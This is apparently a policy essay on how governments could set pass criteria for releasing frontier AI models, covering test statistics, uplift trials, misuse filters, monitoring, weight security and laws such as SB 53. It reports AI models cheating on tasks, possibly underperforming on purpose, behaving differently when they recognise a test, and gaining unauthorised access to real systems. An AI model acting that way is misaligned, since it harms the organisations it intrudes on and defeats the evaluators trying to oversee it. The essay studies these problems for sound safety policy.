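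Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and a 20 per cent chance of missing one that does. This convention is a poor guide for a safety review, where missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that studies of harmful uplift should reverse the priority and accept at most a 5 per cent chance of missing an effect large enough to matter.

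Even a good test would stop many safe models. Suppose officials review 100 models, ten of them dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance of clearing each dangerous model and a 20 per cent chance of stopping each safe one. On average, they would stop 18 safe models and 9.5 dangerous ones. Developers could truthfully complain that about two in three of the stopped models were safe, even though the review was working as intended. Officials would also clear an average of one dangerous model for every 200 models they reviewed.

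### Ruling out a success rate

Suppose a model passes only if it succeeds at a given attack less than 1 per cent of the time. If its true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts would be 0.99^n. That chance first falls below 5 per cent at 299 attempts, so if all 299 fail, testers can rule out a rate of 1 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5 per cent or more at the same confidence takes 59 attempts, all of them failures.

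A short review can show convincingly that a model fails, but it can rarely show that a model passes, because small tests rule out very little. Ten unsuccessful attempts in a row exclude only success rates above 26 per cent, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that same number of attempts for Mythos Preview on its simulated network. Demonstrating an ability takes far fewer runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a harder network, which is enough to put its success rate there above 77 per cent.

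A regulator could save time by accepting a lower level of confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying software trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more at 90 per cent confidence. Even one failure increases the number of trials needed.

A rule that allows no successes can also fail fairly safe models. The table compares a model exactly at a 1 per cent limit with one that is ten times safer.

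| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a 1 per cent success rate | Chance of stopping a model with a 0.1 per cent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 473 | 1 | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 628 | 2 | 5 per cent | 3 per cent |

Increasing the number of attempts from 299 to 628 protects the developer of the safer model, who might reasonably offer to pay for the extra runs. It doesn't give the public any more protection against a model at the limit.

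This calculation assumes independent attempts, which testers seldom have. Suppose they make 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. If results on the same task tend to be alike (a correlation of 0.5), the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither OpenAI's number of attempts nor Anthropic's number of tasks can simply be used as n in the calculation. The paper adds that a "0%" reported without the number of trials may not mean zero successes, because the developer may have rounded.

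Testing for very rare harms requires an impractical number of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, a reviewer can rule out a 1 per cent rate of harmful answers. But if the reviewer began by considering rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely, the same result should still leave the chance of the higher rate at about 44 per cent. When the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds that the model has the higher rate.

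Kaur does not claim that help with biological weapons is that rare, since nobody has good measurements. If it is, officials should stop asking for bigger sets of prompts and look for a different kind of evidence, such as skilled testing that separates dangerous models from safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team of testers would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failure by that team is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts when the harm rate is one in 1,000. A team that succeeds against nearly every model gives no such evidence. But someone first has to measure how often a team succeeds against each kind of model by testing it on models whose abilities are already known.

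### From one attempt to a campaign

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Automated attempts cost little, and the search that found the old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs. A limit on the success rate per attempt therefore means little unless the standard also states how many attempts an attacker could afford.

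Officials could instead set the limit for a whole campaign of 100 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that a campaign has less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, testers would need 5,841 attempts without a success, or about 59 campaigns. Extrapolating from one attempt to 100 can also exaggerate the danger. If a model fails because it lacks one piece of knowledge, it may fail the same way every time, and more attempts would not raise its chance of success.

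For cyber tests, these numbers of runs are feasible. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the British institute's hardest network took a little over five hours and used about $50 of computation. At that rate, 299 runs would cost about $15,000 and take 66 days in sequence, or 22 days on three copies of the network. The full 5,841 runs would cost about $290,000 and need 43 copies running continuously for 30 days. Failed runs might well take longer than successful ones, so the actual time and cost could be several times higher, but a government agency could still afford the tests.

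### Trials with people

Uplift trials need many more people than researchers have usually recruited. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a task without a model, and officials want to detect a rise to 20 per cent with one. With the usual two-sided 5 per cent test and 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real), the trial needs about 199 people in each group. At the 95 per cent power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, it needs about 329.

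The Active Site laboratory trial had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, which gives only about a 41 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 had 100 people in all. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found inadequate samples, missing comparison groups and methods too different to compare.

Detecting a given relative increase takes more participants when success is rare. If only 5 per cent succeed unaided, detecting a doubling takes about 435 people per group. Detecting a fivefold rise, from 5 to 25 per cent, takes only about 80 per group, even at 95 per cent power. The Active Site trial was therefore nearly big enough to detect a fivefold rise but much too small to detect a doubling. Whether a trial is large enough depends on the smallest uplift it needs to detect, so a standard has to specify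 that uplift.

It should also stop developers from treating "no significant difference" as a pass, because a small enough trial will almost always produce that result. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers state the largest acceptable effect in advance and must show that the real effect is smaller. The Active Site trial's pooled range of 0.74 to 2.62 would meet a threefold limit on uplift but not a twofold one, although a regulator should give this result less weight than one from an analysis planned before the trial.

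No trial like this fits in 30 days, because Vaccaro and colleagues say it takes months from planning to analysis. A government that wants such evidence has to start the trial before the developer submits the model, or rely on a trial of an earlier model.

### When a large sample isn't enough

A larger sample reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. Three hundred failed attempts with clumsy prompts show only that clumsy prompts don't work. Kaur makes the general point that a measured rate of harm depends on the testing method as well as the model, so the rate can change even when the model doesn't.

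**Elicitation.** Testers have to show that they got the model to do its best. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one way METR checked this for GPT-5 before its release. An AI system read GPT-5's reasoning during the tests and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which can make a score too high. OpenAI answered a checklist about whether anything could make the results misleading, and its answers made METR more confident in the results.

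A standard could require both checks and a minimum amount of computation, tools and expert time. The checklist takes little effort, but it depends on the developer's honesty, and a voluntary review has no obvious penalty for a wrong answer.

**Tests seen in training.** Training on a test's answers makes a model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures capability, and less dangerous if it measures safeguards. OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra had trained on the answers to ExploitBench, a capability test. In a safeguard test, a model trained to refuse a well-known list of harmful prompts may still answer the same requests in different words. Kaur cites research that found this kind of failure. Public prompts are therefore especially unsuitable for deciding whether safeguards are good enough.

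**Tests that are too easy.** In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. Partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, it concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post about that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached their ceiling too.

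A saturated test can still show that a model is above a low threshold, but not how far above, so it can't show whether the model has reached the upper thresholds.

**Recognising a test.** If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its results may not carry over to ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and had a judge model score how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. The score reached the level of a concrete effect in 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, released in September. Those audits concern behaviour rather than skill at hacking or biology, so the figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 hid any abilities.

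Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. A model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful than usual, in which case a test would overstate the danger.

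Running more trials does not solve this. If a model identifies the setting as a test and uses one strategy throughout, a thousand answers mostly give repeated evidence of that strategy. A more useful requirement would be to run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and report the difference in results.

### Which version, and when to test again

Reviewers need to test a model both without its safeguards and with them. The first test, which Anthropic describes as standard practice for cyber evaluations, shows what the model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards or steals the model's parameters. The second shows what an ordinary user could get from it. A capability threshold should use the first result, and a pass criterion needs both. A developer that reports only the second could describe a very capable model as weak.

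The tools matter as much as the safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues list several things that can increase uplift without any change of model, including better software around it, more computation per answer, further training for a special purpose and a user's growing familiarity with it. Reviewers should give the model every tool that customers will get, and any others that an attacker could easily attach. They also need the exact version that the developer will release. (The British institute got different results from its two versions of Mythos Preview, but ten attempts with each were too few to establish that the newer one really was better.)

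Models now change too quickly for a full review of every version. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A 30-day review of each would have taken the government about three months in total, for one company's product. If the government had reviewed only Mythos 5, users would have had two later versions that no official had examined.

For Mythos 5.1, METR did something in between. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. The assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research, but officials could examine minor updates for cyber and biological risk in a similar way. They would need a way to check the developer's scores, because METR got most of its evidence from Anthropic,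 which could also review and edit the published summary before METR approved it.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift of minor model versions instead of running a human trial for each one. Researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then apply that relationship to the new version's scores. They would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This would save months, but the prediction would rest on little data, because there have been few good trials and each covers only a few models. The prediction would also miss further improvement where models have already mastered a benchmark.

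A standard still has to define which updates trigger a review. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises a similar question about whether the safety reports in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would be due for each model, every year, or after a "material change". The last option fits a release review best, if officials define the term. Further training, more computation per answer, powerful new tools, weaker safeguards and access for a new class of users would all be sensible triggers. So would the discovery of a serious way around the safeguards, which Anthropic says led to the June export controls on Fable 5. Officials should compare each update with the last version that had a full review, not just with the previous release.

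### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have already tried to judge whether a developer's evidence supports a conclusion about safety. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated as "low" the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models acting against their developer's intentions). This danger differs from misuse by hackers or would-be makers of biological weapons, but reviewers face much the same problem in judging the evidence.

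METR published its assessment of that conclusion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion as its best guess, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited capability must be rechecked for each stronger model.

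METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May. It agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

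A pass criterion would have to specify whether a model passes in such a case. If reviewers only have to believe the risk is low, both of these conclusions would count as passes, but the outcome would depend heavily on who the reviewers are and what else they know. If the developer's own evidence must establish that the risk is low, both would count as failures, even though METR thought the risk was low. The second rule seems better for a government standard, because a developer can prepare for it and another reviewer can check the decision. It will produce more false alarms, at least until developers learn to collect better evidence.

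The reviewers' access also affected what they could conclude. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples left out of the public version. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

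METR had much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic used its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, but readers could not check its reasoning.

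The executive order does not provide for a comparable outside check. The NSA's director helps set the cyber threshold and also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that this leaves no independent experts able to catch mistakes, even ones as simple as a miscounted survey answer.

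## Which safeguards would let a dangerous model be released?

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the general public, although its own tests show that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic decided that people could safely use the model for other work if filters blocked access to almost all of its biology capabilities. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, similarly requires "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before a model at the High level is released. A model at the Critical level needs them while it is still in development.

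A pass criterion therefore has to cover the safeguards as well as the model. All twelve company policies that METR compared include safeguards for released models, and nine give conditions for halting a release. But words like "sufficiently" and "adequate" are too vague for a reviewer to check. Developers use several layers of protection, which fail in different ways, so each layer needs to be measured separately.

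### Refusals and filters

Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Reviewers could measure the share of harmful requests it declines, using requests that were not in its training data. They would also need to measure the share of harmless requests it declines by mistake, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Refusal training works wherever the model runs, but anyone who can retrain the model can undo the training.

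Filters are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When Fable 5's biology filter detects a problem, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers the request instead. A reviewer would therefore have to test Opus 5 too.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent. Students and patients benefit, but the figure doesn't measure how well the filter protects against misuse. Anthropic reports only that the new filter still "generally" catches harmful requests and professional research that could be used for good or harm. A standard should require developers to report both the reduction in requests passed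 to the other model and the share of dangerous requests the filter catches, so that they can't reduce complaints by quietly letting more dangerous requests through.

Some published figures concern the strength of safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5's new cyber filter blocks, in over 99 per cent of cases, the technique that led to the June export controls. This figure is the nearest thing to a public pass mark, since officials lifted the controls after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. But nothing shows that officials asked for 99 per cent, and the figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about.

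Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, also reports tests of its biological-weapons filters. Between April and September 2026, the company ran bounties that rewarded people for finding weaknesses in the filters. It then built an automated tester and compared it with the best human entry on eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated tester won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

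The roadmap doesn't report how much forbidden information either side obtained, so the experiment shows which testers did better but not how well the filters worked. The result still matters for a standard, because a developer could truthfully report that skilled people had attacked its filter for months with little success, even though an automated tester might have done better in two days. A requirement should therefore specify how much time and computation the testers get and include the best automated tester available.

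Reviewers also need to define when a safeguard has failed. In its May 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic was most concerned with bypasses that extract detailed, accurate answers to the majority of questions in a field. A regulator could turn this into a rule that a filter fails if any tester gets usable answers to at least five of eight set questions within 48 hours. That rule might suit a threshold based on helping novices, who need help with nearly everything, but it would be too lenient for one based on helping trained scientists, who may need only one answer.

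Anthropic promises that its protections will be at least as robust as its first filters of this kind (which it calls classifiers), but it says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. This means that a filter's test result becomes less reliable over time, so a pass should expire after a few months unless the developer repeats the test.

### Monitoring, account removal and identity checks

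A filter checks one conversation at a time. With monitoring, the developer looks for misuse that the filter missed and for patterns across many conversations, so that it can close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Cases like these show that monitoring catches some attackers, but a reviewer also needs to know what share it misses.

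*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial measure. After each response, Claude briefly assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Fable 5, this method caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations. Since June it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

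These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any misuse that both systems miss. Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate creates a lot of work. If 100 of every million conversations were harmful, the method would catch 78 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, or roughly 128 false alarms for each harmful one caught. Claude's assessments include a priority score, which lets staff read the worst cases first. A standard could test the whole process, including staff, by having testers pose as malicious customers without warning and measuring how many lose their accounts and how soon.

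The review should also require developers to show that their safeguards are running on every platform where people use the model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic at the time.

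Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search what the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate safety testing. That is fairly reassuring, but it depends on one model's classification of old transcripts. Testing the product that ordinary customers use would not have revealed the gap, however strong the filter was. Reviewers need a list of every way to access the model and the safeguards that run on each. Logging should have its own on/off setting.

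Reviewers could also grade the layers together. The reviewers of Tern, the fictional model from earlier, disagreed about whether to assess its filter alone or with monitoring and bans. Suppose the filter stops 97 per cent of attempts, and each blocked attempt has a fixed probability, c, of getting the account closed. If attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds or the account closes will succeed with probability 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97c).

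| Chance that a blocked attempt closes the account | Attacker's chance of success with one account | With up to ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 76 per cent | over 99 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 24 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 6 per cent | 45 per cent |

Monitoring makes a large difference, but much of the benefit is lost if a banned user can keep opening new accounts. A regulator could cap the overall chance of success for an attacker with a stated budget, for instance at 5 per cent, and let each developer decide which layer to strengthen. The calculation is too simple to use directly, because a bypass that works once will often work again, but it shows why a percentage for the filter alone isn't enough.

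Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. They also let developers relax the filters for people with a good reason. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Reviewers could test such a programme by submitting false applications and counting how many are approved.

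The contractor episode shows the risk of weak checks. Outside vendors had vetted the 50,000 people, and Anthropic concluded that an attacker could probably have got hired at one of those vendors. Better checks would still have limits, because confirming a user's name and laboratory doesn't prove that their purpose is harmless. The people in the biological cases that Anthropic reported in September were scientists, and some might have passed such checks. Verified users therefore still need monitoring, perhaps more than other users, because they get more help.

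### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or identity checks. Eleven of the twelve policies METR compared include measures against theft.

A requirement would have to specify which attackers the developer must be able to keep out. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most" presumably leaves out the best-equipped intelligence services. This is a problem for the upper biological thresholds because some of them concern help to state weapons programmes. A state that can steal the model doesn't need to get past its filters.

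Protection of this kind takes years to build. Anthropic aims to make a broad set of security improvements by July 2027, and in October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of its data centres. In May it doubted that moving its work to isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

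Officials could hire a skilled team and give it a fixed budget and deadline to copy a dummy file stored alongside the weights. One failed attempt would be weak evidence that the weights are secure, just as ten failed attacks by a model are weak evidence that it is safe, because a later attempt might succeed. Officials should also check things that don't depend on luck, such as how many employees can copy the weights and whether any of them can do it alone.

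If a developer can't stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, officials have to decide whether to accept that risk. Blocking the release wouldn't remove it, since the weights are on the developer's computers either way. It would make more sense to apply the security requirement during development, as OpenAI does at its Critical level.

### Trusted partners first

Limiting who can use a model can partly substitute for strong filters. In a letter on 26 June 2026, the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 remained restricted (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*). Officials accepted a list of approved users several days before they accepted Fable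 5's new safeguards.

Little is known about how those institutions qualified. In early August De Mooy said roughly 100 organisations had access and noted that the government had published no eligibility criteria. Officials appear to have worked from developers' customer lists. De Mooy calls the result "an industrial policy without accountability", in which researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for access.

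The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The criteria would be based on function, so an organisation would presumably qualify through its work rather than its connections. For example, a company that runs a water system or maintains widely used software could cite that work in its application.

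Partners can't be chosen by function alone, because they also have to protect their access. Suppose each partner has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting an attacker use the model during the partner stage. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such failure is about 39 per cent with 100 partners and over 99 per cent with 1,000. The rural hospitals and small utilities that Executive Order 14409 names as examples probably have the weakest security, so simply adding them to the list could defeat its purpose. It might be better for a security company or a government agency to run the model on their behalf and send them the repairs.

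The standard must also specify when the partner stage ends. Vetted partners seldom attack the filters, so a month without incidents is little evidence that the filters will stop criminals after a public release. During this stage, the developer should hire testers to attack the version meant for the public. A wider release would then depend on their results and on progress in repairing the flaws that the model has found.

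Developers can also stage a release by field. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with one field blocked, then opened part of that field in August. This approach gets most of the benefits to people sooner than releasing the model to a list of partners. But it only works if a filter can separate the dangerous field from the rest, which is harder in cybersecurity because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to attack.

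### Open models

Most of these safeguards are missing from an open model. Users can run it without filters, the developer can't see what they do with it or close their accounts, and theft no longer matters because the weights are public. The model may keep its refusal training, but users can remove it. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, although users could add the material back with further training.

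A pass criterion for an open model therefore has to depend almost entirely on capability. Reviewers would need to test the model with its refusals removed and with the extra training and tools that a capable attacker could add. If the model exceeded the threshold in that state, no safeguard would bring it back below the threshold. The developer could still offer the model through its own servers, where the other safeguards work, and publish the weights later if the danger declined. A mistaken clearance would also be permanent, because published weights cannot be recalled.

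Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the US framework exempts open models, including those made by US companies. Supporters of the exemption can point out that open models don't yet match the best American models. Dahlkamp and colleagues say the administration is trying to contain security risks without regulating so heavily that the US loses the technology race to China. Open models are also cheap, and defenders can run them on their own computers, as Hugging Face did during the July breach. If a Chinese developer has already published an equally capable model, holding back an American one protects nobody and may push users towards the Chinese one.

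The argument that open models are weaker supports a capability threshold better than it supports an exemption. A weak open model would fall below the threshold anyway, so the exemption would matter only for open models strong enough to be reviewed. De Mooy would have reviewers consider how a developer plans to release a model, including whether it will publish the weights.

The argument about Chinese competitors is stronger, but it depends on what is already available. A rule could therefore compare an open model with the best one people can already download. If the new model adds little, the developer could publish it at once. If it adds a great deal, officials could ask for a delay while defenders use it. This would penalise whichever developer is ahead, as some will object, but that developer's release is also the one that changes what attackers can do. A review would be only a small burden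 on the others.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was holding back models because its safeguards weren't good enough. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, describes steps it had taken voluntarily to show its support for new AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. According to the passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

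The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and some coverage confused this with the release pause. The training delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted it. The delay ends on a set date unless Anthropic extends it, but the release pause ends when the filters are good enough, which makes it a pass criterion.

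This criterion is good in some respects because it applies to the safeguards rather than to the model alone, and it requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. In its February roadmap, Anthropic hoped that its existing protections would remain sufficient, but by November it had concluded that stronger models needed better protections. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, so it treated internal use as a risk too.

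An outsider could check very little of this. Anyone can see whether Anthropic puts a new model on general sale, but a company that releases nothing for two months may be waiting for its filters, or it may have no model ready or too few chips to serve one. Johnson, as quoted, doesn't name the delayed models, the standard the filters missed, or the test that showed it. It is also unclear what counts as a "new frontier model". Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same month, and the pause might or might not cover a modest update to it.

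Anthropic (2026) publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with the changes marked, which lets outsiders see when it has loosened a commitment. The version that took effect on 8 July was still current on 2 December. The pause was therefore a management decision rather than a new rule, and management could end it without changing the policy.

None of this is a reason to think the announcement is false. Anthropic gives up revenue by delaying a launch, and because it sold shares to the public on 19 November, a misleading statement about its products could get it into legal trouble. However, the company chose the standard, runs the tests and decides when to resume. Its incentive to judge the filters adequate also grows the longer its competitors sell stronger models.

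The most promising check would come from the outside evaluators that Anthropic has placed inside the company with "employee-like access", including METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Before the next test of the filters, Anthropic could give one of them the pass mark, the testers' budget and the list of products covered. The evaluator would then watch the test and publish whether the filters passed. This would reveal nothing useful to an attacker and would prevent Anthropic from lowering the mark after seeing the result. But Anthropic would have to give up the right to redact, which it used on METR's work in November.

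## What do existing laws, bills and company proposals specify?

California's SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the safety policy it publishes. If that policy had included the company's November pass mark for misuse filters, the state could sue Anthropic for releasing a model that fell below it. But the law lets developers set their own thresholds, so Anthropic could also comply with a much lower or vaguely worded pass mark.

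Most other laws and proposals also require a developer to have thresholds, publish them and keep to them, but give no value for dangerous cyber or biological capability. The table compares California's law and the EU's rules with two American proposals: the US House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Khan's June blueprint for OpenAI.

| Text | Models covered | Who sets the threshold | Does failing block release? | What the public sees |
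|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 training operations | The developer | Only if the developer's own policy does | The policy and a report on each model, with redactions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; the Code is voluntary) | Presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
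| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Over 10^26 operations | The developer, with licensed verifiers judging whether its safeguards are adequate | Only through an emergency order | The policy, model reports and audits, with redactions |
| Khan's blueprint for OpenAI | The "most capable" models | Not specified | No | The government's findings and the developer's response |

### State laws

SB 53's heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm ZwillGen says their published policies must cover how the company assesses models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects its systems and governs itself. Developers must review the policy every year. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether they are following the policy.

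California's AI safety law defines which catastrophes a company has to consider, but not how likely one may be before the company must hold a model back. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* seems too generous, then, in arguing that the definition turns an abstract debate into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". One developer could promise to withhold any model whose filters stop fewer than 99 per cent of attacks, another could set its threshold at 90 per cent, and both would comply. If a third promised "appropriate" filters, the state would have more trouble proving a violation against it than against the other two. The law may therefore give developers a reason to keep their policies vague.

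It is also hard to tell whether a company is keeping its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The public learned about the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms because Anthropic disclosed the failure.

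The best defence of SB 53 is that its drafters did not know enough to set thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes a dilemma in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may expose the public to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying what they disclose. On this view, the law is a way to collect the evidence that a later standard would need.

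The study came out a year after SB 53 passed, and its summary describes several basic choices California still faces in implementing the law, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their policies should be, and how to sort incident reports. It recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. The clearest effect it credits to the law so far is that New York and Illinois have adopted similar ones. After their work on the study, three contributors joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law.

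The law is also modest for political reasons. An earlier California bill would have created new liability for harm caused by AI and required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 is less demanding, with requirements that "companies can fill in as they establish best practices", as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that across the states the most demanding bills failed, while those that followed existing industry practice became law. No state has enacted a threshold that would stop a release, which is unsurprising because most companies have not accepted one in precise terms.

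The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with California's law because all three rely on transparency, safety policies and incident reports. Khan treats their common requirements as a consensus on which Congress should build. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a national rule based on duties it already has to meet, but the laws are similar, and that would make a federal law easier to write. A federal law based on them would also have the same gap unless Congress added its own thresholds.

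Californians can read a developer's policy and its report on each new model, except for anything the developer removes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers' assessments of risks from internal use of their models go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public doesn't see them. There is no official verdict on whether a model is safe enough, because the law does not require the state to make one.

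### The EU's rules

The EU's Code of Practice is structured more like a pass criterion, but companies still choose the values. It requires every signatory to assess risks including cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

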